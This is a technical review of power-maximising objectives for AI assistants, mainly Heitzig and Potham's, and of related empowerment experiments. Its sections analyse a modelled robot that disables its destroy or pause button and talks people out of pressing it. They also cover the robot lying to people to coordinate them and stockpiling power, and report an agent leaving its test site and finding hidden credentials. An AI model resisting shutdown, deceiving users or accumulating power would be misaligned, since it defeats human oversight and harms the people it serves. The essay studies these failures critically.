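### The pause button and the destroy button

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Heitzig and Potham present corrigibility as a property that emerges from their objective, so designers don't have to impose it separately. Proposition 10 is their main support for this claim.

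A person has *x* bits of power without the robot's help and *y* bits with it. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each enabled button adds one bit, because the person can choose whether to use it. At each step, the person has the robot paused with probability *p*, so *p* is also the share of time it spends paused. They destroy it with probability *q*. The person loses the robot's help temporarily by pausing it and permanently by destroying it.

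According to the proposition, the robot will usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button enabled, unless *p*, *q* or the robot's contribution, *d* = *y* − *x*, is too large. In an example with *y* = 100, *x* = 90 and *γ_r* = 0.99, the pause button stays enabled while *p* is below about 1/11.

The proof appears to contain a mistake about units. It treats *x* and *y* as bits, but with *ξ* = *η* = 1 it sets the penalty for a moment with *y* bits at 1/*y*, while the formula for long-term power gives 2^(−*y*). 1/*y* would be correct if *y* were a number of options, as it was in the 2025 version of the example.

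We can redo the comparison with bits. Without the buttons, the penalty at each step is 2^(−*y*). With the pause button, it is 2^(−*y* − 1) while the robot is active and 2^(−*x* − 1) while it is paused. Working through the future steps as the proof does, the robot leaves the button enabled if:

(1 − *γ_r* × *p*) × 2^(−*y* − 1) + *γ_r* × *p* × 2^(−*x* − 1) < 2^(−*y*)

Multiplying both sides by 2^(*y* + 1) and rearranging gives:

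*γ_r* × *p* × (2^*d* − 1) < 1

Heitzig and Potham's approximation for large *x* and *y* is *γ_r* × *p* × *d* < 1. The two conditions agree at *d* = 1 but diverge quickly as *d* moves away from 1. For *γ_r* = 0.99, the table shows the largest share of time the robot can spend paused before it disables the button.

| Bits the robot adds | Published approximation | Recalculated with bits |
|---|---|---|
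| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0001% |

A robot that adds 10 bits (multiplying a person's options by about a thousand) would leave its off button enabled only if the person paused it for less than a minute and a half a day. A robot that the person wanted to switch off for eight hours every night would leave the button enabled only if it added no more than about 2 bits. Stronger inequality aversion lowers the limit on pausing. At *ξ* = 2, the limit for a robot that adds 10 bits falls from 0.1% of the time to 0.0003%.

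This seriously weakens the claim that the agent is corrigible. The proposition's general wording is still true because it makes an exception for large *p* and *d*, but that exception now covers most of the cases that matter, since a more useful robot has a stronger reason to disable the button. Soft maximisation hardly helps. At *β_r* = 5, a robot that adds 10 bits and spends 1% of the time paused is about 5,000 times as likely to disable the button as to leave it enabled.

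The limit for the destroy button is even lower. For a robot that adds 10 bits and is never paused, the person's chance of using that button has to be below about 2.5 in a million per step. One of Nayebi's (2026) formal conditions for safe shutdown is that an agent must not stop people from pressing the button. The robot in Proposition 10 would almost always break this condition for the destroy button, and would break it for the pause button whenever the robot's help was valuable enough.

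Heitzig and Potham are not sure that refusing to be paused or destroyed is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when doing so raises human power as the robot measures it. The weakness in this argument is that it relies on the robot's measurement. People usually press a stop button because something seems to have gone wrong, which is when the robot's estimate of its own usefulness is least reliable. In the model, a press is a random event with a fixed probability, and the robot learns nothing from it.

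Even if the robot could not reach the button, it would still have a reason to talk the person out of pressing it, because long-term power is higher when *p* is lower.

### Norms, shared resources and dangerous tools

Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, such as driving on the right. The robot predicts that people will drive on the right, so driving on the left would cause collisions and reduce people's power. In the 2025 example, the robot meets one driver who doesn't expect it to keep to either side, and it announces that it will drive on the right because that fits the driver's habit.

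Norms that hold people back are harder for the robot to deal with. If a custom keeps Ana out of the workshop, a good model of her behaviour predicts that she won't go in even if she has a reason to. Her capability for using the workshop is then low whether or not the door is locked, so the robot gains little by unlocking it. It might gain more by weakening the custom, but neither paper discusses this.

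Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot splits money equally between two people if each extra unit adds no more power, in bits, than the one before. It may concentrate a resource if small amounts are useless. For example, if there is only enough wood for one wheelchair ramp and half a ramp helps nobody, the robot builds one whole ramp.

The proof assumes that both people get the same power from the same amount of money. Suppose instead that Ana gains one bit of power per unit of money and Ben, who has a disability, needs two units per bit. At *ξ* = 1, a robot with ten units gives six to Ben and four to Ana, which leaves Ben with 3 bits and Ana with 4. This seems a sensible compromise between equal money and equal power.

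The robot is much stricter about tools that people could use to harm themselves. In Heitzig and Potham's coma pill example, the person has 100 options while awake and one in a coma, and having the pill adds at most one option. At *γ_r* = 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step.

This is reassuring for a coma pill, but the same calculation applies to ladders, medicines and cars. Even if a tool gave the person unlimited options, the robot would withhold it if the chance of permanent coma was above about 1 in 10,000 per step. It would do so even if the person understood and accepted the risk, because its calculation includes the likelihood of harm but not the person's reasons for taking the risk. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that the robot would be even stricter about tools for harming others.

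### False beliefs that help people coordinate

The robot can sometimes increase people's power by misleading them about each other. We can adapt Heitzig and Potham's example to a narrow hallway that Ana and Ben want to cross in opposite directions. Each of them can push ahead or give way, and their chances of getting across in time are:

- If both push ahead, each has a chance of 1/6.
- If one pushes ahead and the other gives way, the first is certain to get across and the second has a chance of 1/3.
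- If both give way, each has a chance of 3/4.

Two people each choose whether to push ahead or give way, and each does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. With correct beliefs, one therefore pushes ahead and the other gives way. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other will push ahead, both give way, and the robot's penalty falls from 10 to 3.56 at *ζ* = 2 and *ξ* = *η* = 1.

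The lie doesn't have to be very convincing, because Ana gives way as soon as she thinks there is more than a 60% chance that Ben will push ahead. But she will notice that Ben gave way too, so the robot would have to mislead her again each time they met.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to penalise the difference between what people believe about others and what the robot's model predicts. One natural measure is the extra surprise, in bits, caused by people's wrong beliefs. If Ana and Ben each give a 40% chance to what the other does, the extra surprise is log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits each, or 2.64 bits in total. The lie reduces the robot's original penalty by 6.44, so the new penalty must be at least 6.44/2.64 = 2.4 per bit to make the lie unattractive.

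In most other situations, a weight of 2.4 would be very large. At *ξ* = *η* = 1, taking away all the choices of a person with positive power adds at most 1 to the penalty at that moment, so one bit of misconception would count for more than one person's complete loss of choice. The penalties in the hallway are so large only because each person has a single goal, which breaks the coverage condition. If we add a goal that each of them has already attained, such as standing in the hallway, the lie is still worthwhile but reduces the penalty by only 0.12, and a weight of 0.05 is enough to prevent it. Even that weight is high for people with 10 bits each, since one bit of misconception would count as much as halving the options of about 50 of them.

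The penalty for lost power shrinks exponentially as people gain options, but the penalty for false beliefs does not, so no fixed weight between the two seems right for both powerful and powerless people. A flat prohibition on deception would avoid having to find a weight, but the robot could no longer derive that prohibition from the measure of power.

The remedy also covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, so the robot could still mislead people about the world or about itself. And it judges beliefs by its own model, so if the model is wrong, the robot has a reason to persuade people to believe the same errors.

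In this example, the robot could get the same result honestly by offering to hold Ana and Ben to an agreement that both give way. The objective doesn't favour this over lying, so the robot would do whichever was easier.

### Dependence on the robot

A robot can give people a great deal of power that they lose as soon as the robot breaks down. If they have also stopped practising what the robot did for them, they may end up with less power than they had before. The objective gives a robot little reason to avoid this if its plans assume that it will work forever.

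Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if, at every step, it might fail and do nothing from then on. The assumed chance of failure per step should be above 1 − *γ_r* (1% at *γ_r* = 0.99), so that the expected failure comes before discounting makes it unimportant.

The method works well in a simple case. Suppose a person has 10 bits of power with the robot's help, but only 2 bits after the robot fails permanently. A robot that plans for a 2% chance of failure per step values this as much as a permanent 2.6 bits. It would therefore rather teach the person something that gives them a permanent 3 bits, even though they would have 7 bits less while the robot kept working.

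Giving up help for independence can be a bad exchange. Someone who will always need help, such as a blind person who uses the robot as a guide, may have no way to become independent. If the robot will work reliably for years but plans for failure after 50 steps on average, it gives up most of what it could do for them. If the assumed chance of failure were 0.01% per step, the same arrangement would be worth 8.2 lasting bits, and the robot would keep guiding. But this rate is far below the recommended minimum, so the designer has to decide how much help to sacrifice for independence.

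Planning for failure also affects the pause button, but only indirectly. The limit on pausing stays almost the same for a robot that adds a given number of bits. But the robot now has a reason to increase what people can do without it, and it tolerates more pausing as its own contribution shrinks.

### The robot's own power

A robot can also gain power for itself while increasing people's power. In the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's example with boxes of switches, each switch controls some aspect of the world and none is destructive. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box, and the robot can read the others. It hands over the switches that people can use and immediately opens the next box. Handing over the rest would only use up time, so it keeps them. If each box holds ten switches and people can read four, then after ten boxes they have 40 switches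 and the robot has 60.

In this version, the robot doesn't flip its switches unless it has to in order to open the next box. It stops opening boxes only if some switches are destructive and the risk of flipping one outweighs what people would gain from the next box. An AI system that does research would be in a similar position if only other AI systems could understand some of its results.

Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether a robot's gain in power is a problem as long as people's power grows too. Bales likewise leaves open what has to be true for AI systems' gain in power to mean a loss for people. Under this measure, the robot's gain doesn't reduce people's power unless the robot expects to use it against them. Attainment capability depends on what the robot will probably do, so power it holds in reserve doesn't count. If the robot could lock every door in the house but has no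 plans to, the people inside count as having as much power as if the doors had no locks.

People's power would then depend entirely on the robot's continued good behaviour. To remedy this, Heitzig and Potham propose in the same appendix that the robot plan for the possibility that it becomes corrupted and starts to minimise human power. The world model includes a small chance, at every step, that the robot becomes permanently corrupted. They calculate the corrupted robot's behaviour by reversing the sign of present aggregate power, *P*, and then reverse the sign of long-term power, *L*, at the moment of corruption to convert the result back.

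As stated, this has the opposite of its intended effect. At *γ_r* = 0.99, a future in which one person permanently has *P* bits has an *L* of *P* − 6.6, because the penalties of about 100 steps add up. In a corrupted future, the first sign change makes *L* equal to −*P* − 6.6, and the second makes it *P* + 6.6, so the 6.6 bits are added instead of subtracted. The robot would therefore prefer to be corrupted unless it expected people to lose more than 13.3 bits as a result. A corrupted future in which a person with 10 bits lost them all would still score higher than an uncorrupted one in which they kept them.

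We can easily fix this by multiplying the sum of penalties by 1 − *γ_r* before taking the logarithm. A permanent *P* bits then gives an *L* of exactly *P*, and both sign changes work as intended.

With this correction, power that the robot holds in reserve now counts. Suppose people have 5 bits, the chance of corruption is 0.1% per step, and a corrupted robot could use its switches to take away all their choices. The robot would value this arrangement at only 3.1 lasting bits. If it gave up enough control that a corrupted version would have to leave people with 3 bits, the value would rise to 3.9 lasting bits, even if people had only 4 bits before any corruption. The robot would therefore give up that control.

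The corrected version also gives the robot a reason to accept a pause button. Suppose a person has 2 bits without the robot and 12 with it, and keeps it paused 1% of the time, which is ten times the limit calculated above. Suppose also that a corrupted robot would take away all the person's choices, but a pause button it couldn't disable would let them keep their 2 bits. A 0.0015% chance of corruption per step is then enough for the robot to prefer having the button. This assumes that the person notices the corruption at once and keeps the robot paused from then on. It also requires a world model that can predict what a hostile version of the robot would do.

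## Learning to increase human power: methods and experiments

The example worlds so far were small enough to work out by hand, and in worlds this small a robot can calculate long-term power exactly. For larger worlds, researchers either have the robot learn the values from experience or replace the measure with something easier to estimate.

### Exact calculation

The exact calculation looks circular at first. Attainment capability depends on what the robot will do, the robot's actions depend on power, and power depends on attainment capability. In a world without loops, the robot can avoid the circle by starting with the final states and working backwards, a method known as backward induction. In a final state nobody acts any more, so each capability is simply 1 or 0. For every earlier state, the robot then takes four steps:

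1. It looks up the long-term power of each state that could come next, and from this it calculates how likely it is to take each action.
2. It combines these probabilities with the human behaviour model to get every person's capability for every goal.
3. It combines the capabilities into individual power and present aggregate power.
4. It adds the penalty for the present moment to the expected penalty from the next state onwards, which gives long-term power.

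In the hallway example, the robot would evaluate the rooms first, then the hallway with the door open, and then the hallway with the door locked. One pass is enough because the robot evaluates each state only after the states that can follow it.

The problem is the number of states. Suppose a house has 20 squares and one door, which is either open or shut. If the person, the robot and the key can each be on any square, there are 16,000 states. Adding ten pieces of furniture that can also stand on any square multiplies this by about ten trillion. Recording the time in each state, which removes loops, multiplies it again by the number of time steps.

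In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive an upper bound on the error if the robot ignores everything beyond a certain number of steps. At *γ_r* = 0.99, looking another 230 steps ahead makes this bound ten times smaller, but it starts out very large. With one person, *β_r* = 5 and the constants that prevent division by zero set to 1, the robot has to look about 2,000 steps ahead to get the bound below 0.01. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

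### Learning people's behaviour first, then the robot's

For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot learn from simulated experience. The robot keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every simulated step, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards a new value based on the result. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 if the new value is 1.

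In the first of two learning phases, the robot learns how people would behave. It simulates each person pursuing each goal and estimates how much each action would help the person reach that goal. The simulated robot increasingly takes whichever action is worst for the goal, because the 2025 version assumes that people expect the worst from the robot.

In the second phase, the robot keeps this model of people fixed and learns its own behaviour. It gives the simulated people random goals that change from time to time, and estimates how often they would reach each goal given the robot's current behaviour. These estimates determine the robot's reward. The robot's policy depends only on the state, so it can't tailor its actions to a simulated person's current goal.

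Because individual power is based on a sum over goals, the robot can estimate it from a sample. It multiplies the average contribution of the sampled goals by the number of goals on the list. This saves a lot of computation, but it is least reliable for people with little power. Suppose the list has 10,000 goals and a person can attain ten of them with certainty. A random sample of 100 goals misses all ten about 90% of the time, and the robot then estimates that the person can attain nothing. If the sample contains one of the ten, the estimate is 100 attainable goals, ten times too many. Averaging over many samples corrects this, but slowly, and the errors matter because the power of people who have little counts most in the aggregate.

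Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to settle on stable values. They are less sure about the second, because the robot's policy changes what people can attain, which changes the robot's reward and therefore its policy. Soft maximisation helps because a small change in the estimates causes only a small change in behaviour.

The experiment used a small grid with one person, one robot, a key and a locked door. The person wanted to reach a square behind the door, but the robot didn't know this and treated every open square as a possible goal. The settings were *ζ* = 2, *ξ* = 1, *η* = 1.1, *β_r* = 5, *γ_h* = *γ_r* = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. Both the robot and the simulated person acted more randomly at the start of training than at the end. *β_r* rises during training, but the paper and its supplement give different starting values for it, 1 in one and 0.1 in the other.

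To speed up the first phase, Heitzig and Potham gave the simulated person extra reward for moving closer to the goal. This shouldn't distort the predicted behaviour, because in any state the extra reward shifts the value of every action by the same amount in the long run, and Boltzmann choice depends only on the differences between those values.

In all five training runs, each from a different random starting point, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. It had a reason to move because the person couldn't get past it otherwise, and their capability for the squares behind the door would have stayed at 0.

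The experiment shows that the robot can learn a plan with several steps without a separate reward for any of them. It provides little evidence about whether individual power is a good measure. A robot that maximised channel-capacity empowerment and looked far enough ahead would also have a reason to fetch the key, and Heitzig and Potham didn't compare the two measures. Because the experiment includes only one person, it can't test how the robot treats different people, and *ξ* and *η* act together as a single exponent of 1.1. The supplement's tables of settings don't include a *β_h* for the simulated person, although individual power depends heavily on it. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of only about 55%.

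A table of values is no use in a world where the robot will never visit most states. The supplement therefore describes a version with neural networks, which can estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones, but it gives no results. This version values each later state as if the robot will take its best action there, whereas the theory averages over all the actions a soft maximiser might take. A robot trained this way would underestimate the danger of its own later mistakes.

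In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating their measures at scale and testing them, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The larger experiments, including those with real people, come from research on channel-capacity empowerment and its substitutes.

### Measuring the spread of random outcomes

In 2020, Du and colleagues replaced channel-capacity empowerment with a much simpler measure, because calculating it took too long to train an assistant while real people were using it. From the current state, a program simulates several runs of random actions and calculates the variance of the final states, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The assistant's total reward is its ordinary task reward plus this variance multiplied by a coefficient.

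As Du and colleagues acknowledge, using variance to estimate empowerment works only if the effect of chance is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. Suppose one person can step a metre to the left or right, while the wind blows another person a metre to the left or right at random. The variance is the same for both, but the first person has 1 bit of channel-capacity empowerment and the second has none. Variance also grows with distance. A choice between two rooms ten metres apart has 100 times the variance of a choice between two rooms one metre apart, though each gives 1 bit of empowerment.

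The first experiment compared the substitute with other methods in a grid where an assistant could move heavy blocks out of a simulated person's way. The table shows results for trials that began with four blocks surrounding the person. Each method had 100 trials with random goals.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
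| Goal inference, two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Counting distinct final states | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance of final states | 100% | 6.7 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the person's goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new information, so they were stuck. The two methods that ignored goals avoided this but were slower. The step counts for goal inference with bad lists are misleadingly low because they leave out the failed trials.

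Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could see the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags, and it could override an input it rated much worse than the best alternative. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only on the task reward and 50 with one also trained on the variance bonus. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

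That was a large improvement and, according to Du and colleagues, the first successful use of the idea with real users. But a higher landing rate doesn't necessarily mean players had more control. In an earlier test, the copilot with the bonus landed 9.7% of the time even with a simulated player that never pressed anything. Participants in the study rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the craft was more stable but harder to steer sideways.

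The bonus was also only a small part of the copilot's objective, with a coefficient of 0.001. The main reward was for landing at the right site, so the copilot's training wasn't goal-agnostic. With a much larger coefficient, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still go in many directions and a landed one can't, so this is a clear case where increasing influence can reduce attainment. Individual power would at least reflect the problem, because a player whom the copilot never allows to land has a capability of 0 for every landing site.

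### Learning how much an action matters

Simulating random actions becomes less useful as the world gets more complicated, because random actions rarely achieve much. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate influence from what a person actually does. They call their objective "effective empowerment":

average of [sum over *t* of *γ*^*t* × *I*(*a_t*; *s⁺* | *s_t*)]

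Here *a_t* is the person's action at step *t*, *s_t* is the state at that step, and *I* is again the mutual information. *s⁺* is the state a random number of steps later, about ten on average when *γ* = 0.9. The sum rewards the assistant for helping the person reach states where their actions will have more influence.

Unlike channel-capacity empowerment, this objective depends on the person's habits, so someone in the locked hallway who goes to the kitchen nine times in ten has 0.47 bits instead of 1 bit. This makes the objective easier to estimate, because data on actual behaviour are enough. But the assistant values only the options that people use. If someone always goes to the kitchen, their effective empowerment is 0 whether or not the other rooms are open, so the assistant has no reason to keep them open. The assistant could also raise effective empowerment by making people less predictable.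 If it got the first person to choose between the kitchen and the lounge with equal probability, they would have 1 bit.

Myers and colleagues estimate the objective with three neural networks that each output a list of numbers. The first list represents the current state and both the person's and the assistant's actions. The second leaves out the person's action. The third represents a possible later state.

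The training data pair each moment with a state that followed it and with states that followed other moments. Through contrastive learning, the networks learn to produce lists that match closely for the real pairs and poorly for the false ones. After training, the match between the first and third lists shows how likely a later state is given the person's action, and the match between the second and third shows how likely it is without that information. The difference between the two matches is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the assistant's choices.

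Suppose a person goes to the kitchen and the lounge equally often. Seeing them head for the kitchen doubles the probability that they will end up there, from 0.5 to 1, so the action is worth 1 bit. The assistant receives this value as its reward and learns by trial and error which of its own actions increase it.

#### The guaranteed minimum reward

Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average reward:

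average reward ≥ (*e* / *β*) × √(effective empowerment)

*β* is the person's accuracy, like *β_h*. The result makes four assumptions:

- The person follows Boltzmann choice for some reward function.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1.
- Every state is reachable in the long run.
- The reward functions are spread evenly, so that no state is more likely to be valuable than any other.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because it means that a broom cupboard is as likely to matter as a study, and that influence over anything is influence over something a person might want. If only some states matter, the guarantee no longer applies, and maximising influence can leave people unable to attain any of their goals, as in the example with seven irrelevant switches. The guarantee is also an average over all reward functions, so it doesn't protect a person who has one particular goal.

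Even when the outcomes matter, the measures can favour different states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random single-step worlds, chosen to rule out irrelevant outcomes and mixed-up goals as causes of disagreement. They compared channel-capacity empowerment, individual power and how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. The three were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. A good estimate of empowerment is therefore not an adequate substitute for an estimate of individual power.

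#### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in a version of Du and colleagues' grid with more blocks. With two blocks, their method and the variance method ended up about equally good, though theirs learned more slowly. With more blocks, theirs did clearly better, and the variance method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They also used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant's partner was a program that imitated human players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

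| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Variance | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most useful comparison because the other two alternatives did about as badly or worse. Effective empowerment beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, which is a real improvement but smaller than the comparison with the variance method suggests.

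In one recorded game, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although filling a second, nearly full pot would probably have finished a dish sooner. By following its partner's lead, the assistant made the partner's choice matter more, which the objective rewards.

No real people took part in the experiments. The method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the objective. They add that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that reduces someone's influence, such as a political opponent's.

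### Training a coding assistant to stop at decisions

The same five researchers and a new colleague then moved the idea from games to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). A common complaint about coding assistants is that they suggest large blocks of code, and programmers who accept them then have to find and fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. The researchers therefore train an assistant to write only what is predictable and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

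Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers prepare each training example as follows:

1. They take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut stands for what the programmer has written so far.
2. A language model estimates the probability of each token after the cut, given the text before that token. The model doesn't see the problem that the program is meant to solve.
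3. They multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time.
4. They stop just before the product falls below 2^(−*η*), where *η* is a threshold they choose.
5. They train the assistant to write exactly this stretch of text and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.2. Their running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.17. At *η* = 0.32, the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

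Uncertainty about a token limits how much information the token can give about the rest of the program, which is the connection with effective empowerment. Writing a token that everyone could predict gives the programmer hardly any influence. Ellis and colleagues estimate this uncertainty from the probability of the single token in the example, and describe the estimate as rough.

#### The simulated programmers

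The experiment used three assistants trained on solutions to 4,138 programming problems. A language model wrote these solutions, which served as the "human" text in the training data. In tests on 554 other problems, a larger language model simulated the programmer. In each round, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test. The alternatives were untrained assistants, some with a length limit, and assistants trained on text of fixed or random length.

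| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Predictable text only | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The new method came first in all six combinations, although the difference in the fifth row is within the margin of error. According to the paper's abstract, the average improvement over a trained alternative was 192%. The closest match in the detailed results is the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer, where the success rate was 28.2% compared with 9.7%. The improvement over the best alternative in each row is between 10% and 151%.

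The method also scored best on a measure that gives less credit for a success the more the programmer had to read and write. But in all three cases with Llama 3.3 as the simulated programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had a higher share of their suggestions accepted.

Ellis and colleagues don't report how often the simulated programmers succeeded alone. Both programmers were larger models than any of the assistants, so the best assistant may have been the one that interfered least. Each programmer could also write only ten tokens per round for at most 50 rounds, or 500 tokens in total. It had to accept suggestions to write a longer program, so the test rewarded assistants for saving typing.

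#### The study with 18 people

Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python exercises, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was a Llama model trained with the new method, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | Predictable text only | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
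|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference for the new assistant has a reported p-value of 0.015 from a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives 0.03, which is still reasonable evidence for such a small study. The difference in relevance was not significant.

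The figures for deleted text are less convincing. The new assistant's suggestions were about half as long as the other's, so there was less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were average in length, participants deleted about 22% of the accepted text with the new assistant and 16% with the other. People may have preferred the new assistant mainly because it interrupted them less often and with shorter suggestions. A comparison with an untrained assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions would help settle this.

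The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. At *η* = 4, the limit is about 0.06, so the assistant in the earlier example would also learn to write the fourth token, whose probability was only 0.2. An improbable token isn't always a real decision, since a programmer can often choose between many equally good variable names. Even so, this assistant's training text included much that wasn't obvious.

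#### More power or less typing?

An assistant that writes predictable text doesn't give programmers new options, because they could have written the same programs without it, only more slowly. Heitzig and Potham's measure still counts the time saved as power, because it discounts goals that take longer. If writing a token takes one time step and *γ_h* is 0.999, saving 40 tokens raises every capability by about 4%. At *ζ* = 2, this adds 0.12 bits, whether the person could write two different programs or a thousand. Saved typing can matter more when there is a deadline, since the person might not finish without it.

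Predictability is also a poor guide to which decisions matter. A programmer's choice among four equally likely variable names carries 2 bits of information, while a choice between two equally likely algorithms carries only 1 bit, even though it may determine whether the program works. This is the same problem as in the broom cupboard example.

The more serious problem is that important decisions can be predictable. Suppose 95% of programmers would keep a record of every user's activity, and 5% would leave it out to protect users' privacy. At *η* = 0.32, the assistant learns to write the code that keeps the record, and the 5% have to notice the suggestion and reject it. A threshold on predictability therefore favours whatever most people do, even though individual power counts an unusual goal as much as a common one.

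How much this matters depends on how carefully people check suggestions. If each of ten suggestions has an 80% chance of matching what the programmer would have written, all ten match only 11% of the time, so someone who accepted them all without checking would usually end up with a somewhat different program from the one they would have written. The study's participants rejected or ignored more than nine in ten suggestions, but they were writing short exercises and knew they were evaluating the assistants.

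Ellis and colleagues report what participants preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether their programs worked. A better test would give people unusual programs to write and count how many succeed with and without the assistant.

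## Checking whether people keep their power

A robot that maximises human power constantly estimates how much power people have. An outside inspector can't treat that estimate as evidence of success, because it depends on the robot's own models and list of goals. If any of these is too optimistic, the score will be too high, and the robot will tend to choose the actions whose results it overestimates.

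Suppose a person can choose between two rooms, and the robot replaces this choice with a menu of 50 options, each of which attains a different goal. The person's *β_h* is 2, but the robot assumes it is 5. At *ζ* = 2 and without discounting, the results are:

| | Two rooms | 50 options |
|---|---|---|
| Power, as the robot estimates it | 0.98 bits | 4.82 bits |
| Power, with the correct *β_h* | 0.63 bits | −0.22 bits |
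| How often the person gets what they want | 88% | 13% |

The robot would report a great success, and an inspector who repeated its calculation with the same models would also get 4.82 bits. But the inspector can check the last row without those models by asking people to get a particular option and counting how many succeed.

Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make the whole system fail. They also wrote in 2025 that their approach badly needed testing with real people in large, safety-critical settings. Researchers can already measure some related things, including how much influence AI agents have and how assistants treat their users.

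### How much an agent steers its surroundings

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measures an agent's own influence from text logs. The agents are language models that take actions, such as reading a web page and choosing what to click. The measure is the effective empowerment that Myers and colleagues used for people, with the agent's actions in place of the person's.

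The main difficulty is that the same state can be worded in many ways in a log, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". A program that counted which texts follow which actions would treat these as different states. Song and colleagues therefore use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Like Myers and colleagues, they then compare how well later observations fit when the agent's action is included and when it is left out.

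The method was tested on text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values could be calculated. Its estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When the wording of the grid observations varied, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

The link with task success is less consistent. In a comparison of four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites, models with higher estimates also did better on three of the four sites, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no relationship, possibly because the tasks required reasoning about prices. The correlation over all four sites together was only 0.39. In a test of three sizes of one model on simulated customer service, the estimates put the models in the same order as their success on airline tasks, which would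 happen by chance one time in six. On retail tasks the order reversed, because the smaller models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and the estimate counted these as influence.

Another model had a high estimate on the imitation of Reddit although it did badly on the tasks. In 40% of its runs, it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of skill, but a safety inspector would want to know that an agent had left its test environment.

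Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration pages, so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. One agent succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The average estimate was 0.27 bits when agents typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when they typed invalid ones. True values can't be negative, so the estimates are imprecise, but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant. An inspector could use this method to find moments when an agent gains access to something, without listing them in advance. It wouldn't show whether people lost any power, because the agent gains the same influence whether or not its user wanted it to log in.

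### What assistants do to their users

Sharma and colleagues looked at the users instead, in conversations from one week of December 2025. Since a conversation rarely shows what someone values, they mostly rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation in which the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort beliefs. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a larger one rated the rest.

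| What they counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
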